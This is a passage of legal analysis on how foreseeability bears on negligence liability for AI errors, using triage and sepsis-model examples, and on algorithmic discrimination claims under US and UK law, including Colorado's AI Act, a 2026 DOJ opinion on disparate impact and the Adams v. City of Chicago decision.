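These arguments counter the strong claim that AI errors fall outside the legal idea of foreseeability. They are much less helpful to a patient whose doctor had no way of detecting the error. Selbst already accepts that the category of harm is foreseeable in that case, but the patient still cannot identify a precaution the doctor failed to take.

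Broad categories also do not settle who should pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that general foreseeability helps establish a duty of care but argues that it does not show how to divide fault among several parties. In the triage case, the developer, the hospital and the supplier of the monitor could all have foreseen that a patient might wait too long. Their shares of the blame would depend on who knew about the blank readings and who could have corrected them.

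A more basic objection is that a broad enough category makes everything foreseeable. Every injury involving a model fits the description "the model was wrong and someone was hurt". If foreseeing that were enough, foreseeability would no longer limit liability, and the distinction between fouling and fire in *The Wagon Mound* would have no equivalent for AI.

The problem is greater for systems that can do many things. Selbst suggests that if an AI system could do anything, knowing this might paradoxically make more kinds of harm foreseeable. Herbosch sees the opposite danger, that a sufficiently general system could behave in ways that make even the category of harm unpredictable. Both assume that current systems perform specific tasks. That assumption no longer holds for every system. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes foundation models that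 work across many domains and increasingly act as agents. The assumption still holds for a triage score, whose only possible error is to rank patients in the wrong order.

The risk standard partly answers this objection, because a court applying it can describe the harm only as broadly as the danger that made the precaution necessary. If the missing precaution is a nurse's check, that danger is delayed treatment, not every injury that involves the model.

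The objection has more force when the claimant's proposed precaution is vague. After almost any accident, someone can say that the firm should have done more testing. For foreseeability to remain a real limit on liability, a court would have to ask which test the firm omitted, why a careful firm would have run it, and what that test would probably have shown.

### Who made the model unpredictable

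Another answer to the gap argument is that models are more predictable than it assumes. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, objects to descriptions of AI as autonomous and unpredictable. Kim argues that the relationship between a model's input and output is objective and deterministic, and that any harm results from human decisions about how to use the model. On this view, the main difficulty for tort law is that so many people contribute to the result.

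In principle, a hospital with a fixed triage model could find out how the model would score any patient by entering that patient's details. The hospital could have discovered the problem with the monitor by entering one record with a blank blood pressure. But it could not have tried every combination of symptoms and readings, so it would have needed some reason to test a blank one.

Abungu places more responsibility on developers. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over a design that people can understand, which makes their systems hard to predict. Abungu calls these decisions "abstraction choices". On this argument, it would be unfair for a developer to escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that its own decisions created.

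Abungu's proposal covers personal injury, including harm to mental well-being, caused by AI agents that carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. Courts would keep existing law where it already favours claimants. In states that use foreseeability to decide duty, judges would accept as a general matter that such agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or behaviour that conflicts with human intentions. Juries would still consider the detailed facts when deciding breach and proximate cause. The change could help an injured person get a claim against a developer before a jury, but it would make little difference to a patient suing a hospital, which already owes its patients a duty of care.

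Opacity is more of a choice with some models than with others. Caruana and colleagues built a pneumonia model with a readable rule, and a hospital that buys a simple risk score may also be able to choose a readable one. Developers have less control over the opacity of large neural networks. Abungu acknowledges that researchers are still far from explaining how these networks reach their outputs. The relevant choice may then be the earlier decision to use such a network for a task where errors can injure people.

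A developer that could find a model's faults may prefer not to look. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), argues that the parties best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to do so. Ramakrishnan worries that liability itself may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Under a negligence rule, an internal report that reveals a fault can become the claimant's best evidence. A firm that ran no test can still be liable, but the claimant has to show what a test would have revealed.

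Rane would change this by having the law presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that AI should not make decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm. A firm could rebut these presumptions by publishing a full analysis of how its model behaves, or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of its actual uses. Rane also lists data and code that outsiders can verify, and a review before anyone uses an approved model for a new purpose.

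Courts would ask whether unpredictable behaviour by the model could cause serious harm in the setting where the firm used it, and whether a person could override an unreasonable decision. Both answers would count against the hospital in the triage example, because a wrong score could be fatal and no nurse checked it. A representative test might also have included patients on the new monitor. Under the presumptions, the man's family would therefore have to prove much less about which test the hospital should have run.

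### Using the failure itself as evidence

Ramakrishnan would let a negligence claim over a foundation model reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safe performance. The idea comes from product liability, where a malfunction doctrine lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. The jury could still decide that the developer had taken reasonable care.

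Negligence law already has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur*, which allows a jury to infer carelessness from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. The rule is hard to apply to predictive models because even a carefully built model makes errors. Ramakrishnan's test would avoid this difficulty by comparing the model's behaviour with what people were entitled to expect.

If courts extended the malfunction doctrine to a triage score, the man in shock would have a strong case for using it, because few people would expect a safe system to give him low priority. A patient with vague symptoms whom the model ranked slightly too low would have a weaker case, since users who know the error rate is 1% should expect some mistakes of that sort. The doctrine would help most with glaring errors, which a human check is also most likely to catch, and would do little for the patients who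 concern Selbst.

*Bridging the Gap* proposes to base liability on the reason for the failure. It would require developers to prioritize provenance, a record of where the parts of their work came from. In the triage case, such a record might show that a programmer had told the model to treat blanks as normal readings, or that the hospital had ignored the developer's warning about missing data. A different party would be responsible in each case, even though the patient's injury was the same.

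This approach depends on finding the reason for an error. Herbosch also expects careful developers to keep accurate logs, especially if a model continues to learn after deployment. But Rane points out that when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even the people who built its AI are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. A court would need a rule for failures that nobody can explain, and choosing one would again raise the question of who bears the loss.

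A failure may also be evidence of what the firm should have known. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) asked Weil how well juries would carry out the calculations that Weil's damages proposal requires. Weil replied that juries should estimate the risk that the developers ought to have recognised when they trained and deployed the system. The way the system failed is useful evidence of that risk, but Weil warned against reading too much into it, because the developers did not know that it would fail in that particular way.

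### How well tests predict results in use

What a firm should foresee depends partly on how far it can trust its own tests. Evidence from medicine gives it some reason to expect trouble even when results before deployment are good. Selbst cites research finding that tools supporting doctors' decisions had mostly failed when they moved from research into clinical practice, because doctors did not trust them or the tools did not fit the way doctors worked.

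In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested a model that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a medical records company, had built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Wong and colleagues checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019.

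Wong and colleagues measured how often Epic's sepsis model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without it. A model that assigned scores at random would do so 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. Part of the difference may be due to how each defined sepsis and its onset.

| Result at the alert threshold in the Michigan study | Number | Share |
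|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with sepsis | 2,552 | 7% of all stays |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 | 67% of sepsis cases |
| Stays the model flagged | 6,971 | 18% of all stays |
| Flagged stays in which the patient had sepsis | 843 | 12% of flagged stays |

Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. As Selbst discusses, doctors who receive too many warnings begin to ignore them. Testing a model on old records can show how many false alarms it produces, but not how staff will respond after many of them.

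The publication date affects whether the model's errors were foreseeable. A hospital that adopted the model before 2021 could say it relied on the developer's figures, although a careful hospital might still have asked how the model performed elsewhere. After 2021, a hospital had specific reason to doubt that those figures would hold for its own patients. It could check by running the model on its past records before acting on any scores. If the check took little effort compared with the harm it could prevent, a hospital would struggle to justify omitting it.

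People who use a model can also get better at predicting its errors with experience. Selbst describes a study of a sepsis tool at Duke University's hospitals, in which Mark Sendak and colleagues found that staff developed new expertise and intuitions about the tool over time. If users begin to recognise the patients for whom a tool tends to fail, reasonable care may come to include watching for those patients, and it might then be careless to miss an error that nobody could have been blamed for when the tool was new.

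Whether a model's disparities between groups are foreseeable is a separate question, because its accuracy can change while the disparities stay the same. Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Retiring Adult*, using the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year in every state, so the researchers could train a model in one state or year and test it in another. In one task, a model predicted whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The 2018 data for this task cover about 1.66 million people.

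When a model was moved from one state to another, its accuracy and its disparities between groups could each get better or worse, unpredictably. Results over time were steadier, and the measures of disparity changed less from year to year than accuracy did. These findings are about predicted income in survey data, so they may not hold for mortgage applicants, whose numbers and circumstances can change quickly with interest rates.

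They suggest that a lender which takes h1 into a new state should expect its 8-point gap to change and should measure it again there. A lender that stays in the same market has less reason to expect a large change, although small differences, such as between 8 and 9 points, can arise by chance. The study would not have helped the lender choose between its two models in either case, because it gave no reason to expect that h1's gap would grow while h2's would shrink.

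## Where foresight matters in discrimination law

The mortgage lender knew from its own test that h1 would probably approve fewer women than men, but it did not choose the model in order to refuse women. In US law, a claim of disparate treatment depends on the firm's intent, while a claim of disparate impact has traditionally depended on the effect of its actions. Foresight is not an element of either claim, though it can influence the outcome of both.

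### Why foreseeing a disparity is not the same as intending it

The leading case is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for many civil service jobs, and more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, who was not a veteran, did well in the examinations but kept losing jobs to veterans with lower scores. Anyone could have foreseen that the preference would exclude most women, but the Supreme Court upheld it. It held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The state must have acted at least partly "because of" the harm to women, not just "in spite of" it.

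*Feeney* was a constitutional case about a state, but courts also use its definition of intent in statutory claims against private firms. That definition is narrower than tort law's. Páez (2021) notes in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* that a person in tort law intends a result if they act to bring it about or know that it is substantially certain to follow. A lender that was substantially certain of a gap between men and women would have intended it under tort law but not under *Feeney*.

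Foresight can still be evidence of intent. A few weeks after *Feeney*, in *Columbus Board of Education v. Penick*, the Supreme Court upheld a finding that an Ohio school board had deliberately segregated its schools. The trial judge had relied partly on the foreseeable effects of the board's decisions, such as where to build schools and how to draw attendance zones. The Court accepted those effects as evidence of a forbidden purpose, though they would not have been enough alone.

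This evidence is weak in the mortgage example. The lender's two models had tied, so its choice of h1 is not evidence of its attitude to women. If the test had instead shown a gap of 8 points for h1 and 2 points for h2, with equal accuracy and cost, and the lender had chosen h1 without giving a reason, a court could more easily infer that it wanted the larger gap. Carelessness or haste would also explain that choice, however.

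A company that explicitly uses a protected trait in a model can be liable for discrimination even if it didn't intend any harm. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women on average live longer. The prediction was accurate for women as a group, and the employer had no evident hostility towards them. The Supreme Court still held that the employer had discriminated, since many individual women would not live longer than the average man. A lender that used an applicant's sex as an input to h1 would face the same objection, regardless of what it foresaw.

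Most disputes about models lack such direct evidence. Páez considers disparate treatment unworkable against algorithms because most algorithmic bias is unintentional, and a firm that meant to discriminate could use a neutral-looking input in place of race or sex. Claimants therefore tend to rely on disparate impact.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers because Congress had been concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

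In 1991, Congress added rules for disparate-impact claims to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that disputes much of the doctrine, sets out the three steps of such a claim.

| Step | Who has to prove it | What they must show about a hiring model | Does foresight matter? |
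|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Claimant | The employer's use of the model causes a disparity | No |
| Business necessity | Employer | The model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity | Not directly |
| Alternative | Claimant | The employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity | Possibly |

A hypothetical delivery company uses a model to hire seasonal drivers. In testing, the model selects 50% of the men and 45% of the women. During the hiring season, 2,000 men and 2,000 women apply, and the model selects 1,000 of the men (50%) and 760 of the women (38%). The company is surprised that the gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 12.

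A common way to judge such a gap is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the federal government's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact:

in testing, 45% ÷ 50% = 0.90; in use, 38% ÷ 50% = 0.76.

The model met the rule in testing but not in use. At this step, the women need to show only that the model caused a disparity among the people it was used on. The company's expectations are irrelevant, so even extensive, careful testing would not help it.

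Passing the four-fifths rule does not end the inquiry either, because courts also consider whether a gap could be due to chance. The mortgage lender's rates of 51% and 60% have a ratio of 0.85, which passes. But with 10,000 people in each group, the 9-point gap is almost 13 standard errors, far more than the two or three that courts often treat as significant. According to Páez, some vendors make sure their hiring models satisfy the rule so that clients will not have to justify them.

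The company could still dispute causation. If more of the women who applied that season lacked a driving licence, it might argue that a change in the applicants had widened the gap. The women would reply that the model still caused the refusals by counting the missing licence against them. This reply is stronger if the model gave the missing licence more weight than the job warranted. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court required "robust causality" in housing claims, to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create.

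At the second step, the company has to justify the model, for example by showing that drivers with high scores deliver more parcels on time. Whether it anticipated the disparity again doesn't matter, although it will find the justification easier to prove if it studied the model beforehand. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the essential question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows also warns that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot adequately explain. Such an employer may not have foreseen the disparity, but it will also have trouble showing that its model is related to the job.

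If the company succeeds, the women can still win by identifying an alternative practice. The employer's knowledge may matter at this third step, depending on what it means to "refuse" a practice. Páez thinks claims against opaque models usually become hopeless here, because an outsider cannot tell whether other data or a different design would have produced a smaller gap. Claimants usually lost even before hiring models were common. Páez cites a study by the law professor Michael Selmi, which found that in selected years between 1983 and 2002 they won about 25% of disparate-impact cases in federal district courts and 19% on appeal.

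Age claims differ because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Under a regulation the EEOC adopted in 2012, one relevant consideration is how far the employer assessed the practice's effect on older workers. The claimant need not prove foresight, but an employer that looked for a disparity beforehand has a better case that it acted reasonably.

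### What a claimant can recover without proving intent

A claimant who does not have to prove fault may receive less, but how much less varies with the statute.

| Area of law | Remedies without proof of intent | What worse conduct can add |
|---|---|---|
| Employment (Title VII) | Court orders, back pay, legal fees | For intentional discrimination, compensatory and punitive damages, capped at $50,000 to $300,000 per claimant according to the employer's size |
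| Housing, including mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | Court orders, actual damages, legal fees | Punitive damages, with no cap in the Act |
| Other credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act), if disparate-impact claims remain available | Court orders, actual damages, legal fees | Punitive damages of up to $10,000 for an individual, or the lesser of $500,000 and 1% of the lender's net worth for a class |

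The difference is greatest in employment. A woman rejected by the delivery company's model could recover her lost wages but not damages for distress, while a woman wrongly refused a mortgage by h1 could claim for both distress and the extra interest she paid elsewhere.

Back pay can still be expensive. If the model had selected women at the same rate as men, the company would have hired 240 more of them. Nobody may be able to say which 240, and courts have sometimes dealt with this by calculating the total loss and dividing it among the eligible applicants. If each lost job was worth $5,000 after deducting what the women earned elsewhere, the total would be

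240 × $5,000 = $1.2 million.

Good faith is not normally a reason to withhold back pay, as the Supreme Court held in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). But in *Manhart* the Court refused to order refunds of the women's past pension contributions, partly because pension administrators could reasonably have believed that their plans were lawful. The administrators had always known that women were paying more, but they had not foreseen that the law would forbid it. A company that failed to foresee its model's effects, rather than the law, would therefore have difficulty relying on *Manhart*.

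### Disparities that nobody can explain: the UK rule

The UK equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. An employer or lender is liable if a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a general skills test that civil servants had to pass before they could be promoted. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Differences that large had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising randomly, but nobody knew why they had occurred. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to identify the reason.

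The Supreme Court disagreed. The claimants had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered it themselves, but they did not have to explain the disadvantage. Lady Hale pointed out that an employer may be unaware of a practice's effect, and that having to justify the practice carries no stigma. She also said that a wise employer would monitor the effects of its practices and try to change any practice that caused a disparity.

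*Essop* matters for predictive models because the disparities they produce can be just as hard to explain. A claimant could rely on the selection rates without knowing how the model produced them. The employer's lack of intent would mainly affect the remedy. If an employment tribunal finds the discrimination unintentional, it must consider a declaration or a recommendation before it can award compensation.

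Public bodies also have a duty to investigate beforehand. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered facial recognition software that police had used to look for suspects in crowds. The police had never tried to find out whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias, and its manufacturer would not reveal details of the training data because they were commercially confidential. The court held that the police had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider equality in their decisions, even though there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

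The claimant in *Bridges* succeeded on this point without proving a disparity, while the claimants in *Essop* did not have to prove that their employer had failed to investigate. The duty in *Bridges* does not generally bind private lenders or employers, but it could bind a public hospital that buys a scoring model. The hospital would then have to make its own enquiries even if the supplier kept details of the model secret.

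### The proposal to treat algorithmic discrimination as negligence

Some US scholars would make foresight central to discrimination claims. In 1993, the law professor David Oppenheimer proposed treating employment discrimination as a breach of a duty of care. An employer would be liable if it knew or should have known that a practice had discriminatory effects and could have prevented them without sacrificing its legitimate needs.

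Páez applies this theory to hiring models, where an employer can call an opaque model's results unforeseeable, as a defendant can in medical negligence. Páez answers that by 2021 there was so much evidence of bias in hiring systems that discrimination had become "foreseeable by default". An employer would therefore need to take precautions with any new model, and harm would count as unforeseeable only if it had done so. A claimant would only have to show that the employer had taken no precautions.

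The evidence behind this presumption varies in strength. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés from a male-dominated industry, then abandoned it after finding that it penalised résumés containing the word "women's". Le Chen and colleagues studied more than 855,000 candidates on three résumé search engines and found significant differences between how men and women ranked as groups, but the gap was small between individuals with similar features. These examples are good reason to test a hiring model, but they do not show how large a disparity an employer should expect from its own.

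Páez also blames secrecy for what employers fail to foresee. Employers and vendors seldom disclose the models they have discarded as discriminatory. Drug researchers face a similar problem. Companies do not publish most unsuccessful Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug's safety in people, so later researchers may underestimate the danger of similar drugs. Páez would have employers and vendors publish reports on a model's purpose, data, performance, uses and earlier versions. A careful employer would have to read the reports on similar models, so each report would add to what the next employer ought to foresee.

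Causation is a harder problem. Páez argues that if an employer had tested its model properly, the discrimination would probably not have happened. That is plausible if the employer ran no tests, but less plausible if, like the mortgage lender, it ran tests that gave it no reason to prefer h2.

The proposal would help claimants most against firms that had ignored the danger, but it could leave claimants worse off than the traditional rule if the firm had been careful. The delivery company had tested its model and passed the four-fifths rule, so it could argue that the 12-point gap was unforeseeable and owe nothing. It would still have to justify the model under traditional disparate impact law. Páez accepts that the change would need new legislation.

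Ifeoma Ajunwa, another law professor, has proposed a stricter rule. An employer's failure to audit and correct its hiring system would itself be initial evidence of discriminatory intent, and the employer would have to prove that its practice was not discriminatory. Páez objects that the rule goes against a general trend from strict liability towards reasonable care. The rule would also stretch intent well beyond *Feeney*, because an employer that never looked for a disparity may not have known of one, let alone wanted it.

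### Colorado's statutory duty of care

Colorado adopted a version of the negligence approach in its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act, Senate Bill 24-205. As enacted, the act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". It covered decisions with important consequences in areas such as employment, lending, housing, insurance and healthcare.

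The act required a firm using a covered system to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, and tell people when it had used the system to help make a decision about them. A firm that complied was presumed to have taken reasonable care, although the state could rebut the presumption. A firm that discovered discrimination had to report it to the attorney general within 90 days.

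Under these rules, the mortgage lender would have had a good defence for choosing h1, because it had tested for a disparity and found the models equal. A woman refused a loan could not have sued under the act in any case, since only the attorney general could enforce it. Her claims under the Fair Housing Act would have been unaffected.

The duty was due to begin in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 while they continued to argue about its content. The 2024 wording may since have changed, so it is worth checking for later amendments before relying on it.

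### The federal dispute over likely intent

While Colorado's act made foresight the test, the federal government moved towards a test of intent. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Office's main objection was that employers would make decisions based on race to avoid liability for unequal results.

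The opinion relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven's fire department had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact can be constitutional only as a way of finding practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It would change each of the three steps:

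- A claimant would have to show, from the start of the case, that the particular practice caused the disparity and that outside factors did not.
- An employer could justify a practice by showing that it was a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Selection procedures such as aptitude tests would be presumptively job-related.
- A claimant would have to prove that an alternative was equally effective, taking its cost and other burdens into account. Reasonable doubt about either would defeat the claim.

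The delivery company would probably win under this version. It could argue that a model predicting on-time deliveries is a selection procedure like any other, and that using one was rational.

The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the opinion's reasoning in an abstract published on Legal Theory Blog (*Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). They argue that disparate impact is in the express language of Title VII and that the doctrine does not require racial proportionality. They also say the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that it ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions.

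The rules on remedies support their reading of the statute. In 1991, Congress allowed damages for intentional discrimination but expressly excluded practices that were unlawful because of their disparate impact. That distinction would make little sense if disparate impact were only a way of proving intent. But recent authority also supports the opinion. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination, even though Congress had written that section to cover discriminatory results. A court could extend that reasoning to employment.

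For now, the DOJ opinion has changed enforcement more than the law. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a commentary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, describes the opinion as binding only the EEOC. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact claims in court (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*), but those who depend on the EEOC are likely to find it harder to succeed (CBS News, *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*).

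The EEOC has also begun to withdraw its own guidance. It announced on 29 October 2026 that it had voted the day before to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring, with immediate effect. A larger change would be the withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported that the EEOC had put this withdrawal on its regulatory agenda, which states the agency's plans but does not change the law. By late October, the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawal would remove a familiar benchmark for employers, but claimants could still use selection rates and tests of statistical significance to prove a disparity under Title VII itself.

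The best-known private case about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, the judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his disparate-impact claims to continue. She accepted that Workday, although not the employer, could be liable as an agent of the companies that used its software. In May 2025, without deciding whether the software had discriminated, she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join.

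The Justice Department's opinion does little to help Workday with the age claim. It expressly excludes the Age Discrimination in Employment Act from its analysis, because age classifications are not as constitutionally suspect as racial ones.

### Whether a test of likely intent would make foresight matter more

If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view, a firm's foresight would probably matter much more than it does now. A firm cannot choose a model because of the model's effect on women if the firm does not know about that effect. Evidence that the effect surprised the firm would therefore weaken the inference of intent, whereas under the traditional rule such evidence is irrelevant to whether a disparity exists.

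The opinion does not formally require foresight, and it favours an objective inference over proof of what someone was thinking. But its account of the third step depends on a choice between known options. Under its reasoning, an employer who rejects an alternative with "no downside" is more likely to have wanted the disparity. The opinion concerns employment but draws on the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities*, so a mortgage lender could make a similar argument.

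| What the lender knew when it chose h1 | Traditional disparate impact | A test of likely intent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it had not tested for a disparity | It must justify the gap | Little evidence of intent, unless it avoided testing on purpose |
| The two models had tied | It must justify the gap, and the parties may dispute whether h2 counts as an alternative | Little evidence of intent |
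| h2 was equally good and had a smaller gap | It would probably lose | A court could infer intent |

Foresight alone would still not prove intent, for the reason given in *Feeney*. A lender that knew about the gap could say it accepted the gap for the sake of accuracy or cost. That explanation would usually succeed under the opinion's version of business necessity.

The opinion also leaves a firm that knows about a disparity at legal risk whether or not it switches models. Refusing an equally good model with a smaller racial gap may be evidence of discrimination, but even a neutral change counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that switched models because of the gap could therefore face a claim from people outside the group the switch was meant to help. The opinion does not fully resolve this conflict. The employer's best answer might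 be that no group had lost out, just as h2 would have approved as many men as h1, but an individual whom only the old model would have selected could still object.

A firm that never measures a disparity avoids this choice. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that employers often do not know a practice's effects until they study them. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the opinion could complicate employers' decisions about whether to continue these studies. Stopping them would be risky because private claimants can still bring traditional disparate-impact claims, and a firm that has not looked for a disparity cannot correct it before they sue.

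## When a less discriminatory alternative counts as available

An employer that has justified its hiring model can still lose a disparate-impact case if a claimant identifies a less discriminatory alternative. Title VII also requires that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative, a condition with no counterpart in the rest of the test. An employer cannot refuse an alternative it never had a chance to adopt, so a court has to ask what the employer could have done when it made its decisions, and perhaps what it knew. An employer's ignorance does not affect whether its model caused a disparity, but it may mean that the employer did not refuse the alternative.

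In *Albemarle*, the 1975 case on back pay, the Supreme Court also said that a claimant could answer a justified test by pointing to a less discriminatory one, which would be evidence that the employer was using its own test as a "pretext" for discrimination. In 1989, the Court made alternatives much harder to prove in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*. Congress responded in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. But the law on that date was unclear, because the Supreme Court had decided few disparate-impact cases and had never settled what an alternative was (Black, Koepke and colleagues, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, 2024).

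A court could read "refuses" in at least three ways:

- The employer could have used the alternative and did not.
- The employer knew that the alternative would meet its needs with a smaller disparity, and still did not use it.
- Someone proposed the alternative, and the employer did not take it up.

The First Circuit's *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016) contains a strong argument against requiring proof that the employer knew of the alternative. An employer that knowingly passed over an equally good and less discriminatory practice would in effect be discriminating on purpose, and a disparate-impact claim does not require proof of purpose. However, the Seventh Circuit in *Price v. City of Chicago* (2001) still described the alternative as a way to show that the employer's explanation was a pretext.

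Lamber (1985), in *Alternatives to Challenged Employee Selection Criteria*, tried to separate two uses of an alternative as evidence. A claimant who offers an alternative as evidence of intent probably has to show that the employer knew of it. But whether or not the employer knew, the alternative may also show that a test is only weakly connected with the job, or that the employer's interest in using that particular test is not very important.

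### The Chicago sergeants

The most detailed decision on availability is the Seventh Circuit's *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006). Chicago ranked police officers for promotion to sergeant by their scores on a 1994 examination, which had two multiple-choice papers and an oral exercise. Both sides agreed that the examination had a disparate impact on minority officers and that it was job-related, so the court had to decide whether the city had refused a less discriminatory alternative.

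| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | The city begins to fill 20% of detective and similar posts on merit |
| 1994 | Officers take the sergeants' examination |
| February to March 1995 | The city uses merit in some promotions from sergeant to lieutenant |
| 16 January 1997 | A task force recommends making 30% of future promotions to sergeant on merit |
| 22 February 1997 | The city makes the disputed promotions from the 1994 list |
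| August 1998 | The city first uses merit to promote officers to sergeant |

The officers argued that the city could have made 30% of the February 1997 promotions on merit, meaning supervisors' ratings of how well officers did their work. Their best evidence was that the city did so the following year. The trial judge excluded that evidence and decided the case for the city without a trial.

The judge relied partly on Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under this rule, if a shopkeeper mends a loose stair after a customer falls, the customer cannot use the repair to prove negligence. Otherwise, people might put off repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves. The customer may still use the repair for another purpose, such as proving that mending the stair was feasible if the shopkeeper denies it.

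The Seventh Circuit held that Rule 407 did not bar evidence of the 1998 process. The rule covers an injury or harm caused by "an event", which does not naturally describe a disparate impact. Even if the rule applied, the officers were using the later process to prove that an alternative had been available, which fell within the exception for feasibility. The trial judge had also thought the evidence irrelevant to what the city could have done earlier. The Seventh Circuit disagreed, following a 1981 Sixth Circuit decision, *Chrisner v. Complete Auto Transit*.

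An employer that replaces one model with another may therefore give earlier applicants evidence that it could have used the new model all along. That could make employers slower to switch, the kind of effect Rule 407 is meant to prevent. The court did not discuss this risk. But a later switch shows only that the employer could use the new model by the time it switched, and in *Adams* the officers needed to prove that the city could have used merit 18 months earlier.

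They lost on that point. On 22 February 1997, the city had no procedure for judging the merit of candidates for sergeant and had never validated one. After the task force reported, an expert spent months analysing the sergeant's job and developing criteria, and the city trained the people who would nominate candidates. The whole process took about 19 months, but the disputed promotions came only five weeks after the recommendation.

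The court did not accept that the city could have chosen sergeants with a process it used for other ranks. Sergeants supervised people and detectives did not, so the city would have had to judge the supervisory ability of officers who had never supervised anyone. Candidates for lieutenant were already supervisors, and in 1994 there were only 765 of them, compared with 4,700 candidates for sergeant.

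Judge Williams dissented, arguing that nothing in Title VII requires an alternative to have been validated before it counts as available. Because the city had begun using merit promotions for lieutenants eight days after they were recommended, she thought a jury could reasonably find that five weeks was enough for sergeants. She contrasted the case with one in which Atlanta firefighters with a skin condition had asked to keep very short beards. That alternative was unavailable because the city had produced extensive evidence, which anyone could check, that beards were unsafe. In Chicago, the main obstacle was the city's own timetable, and Williams warned that accepting it would invite abuse by bad-faith employers.

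The majority agreed with the dissent that an alternative can be available even if the employer has not finished studying it. The officers could have won by showing that the city could feasibly have developed and applied a valid process in time. "Available" can therefore include a practice that does not yet exist, if the employer could have created it in time.

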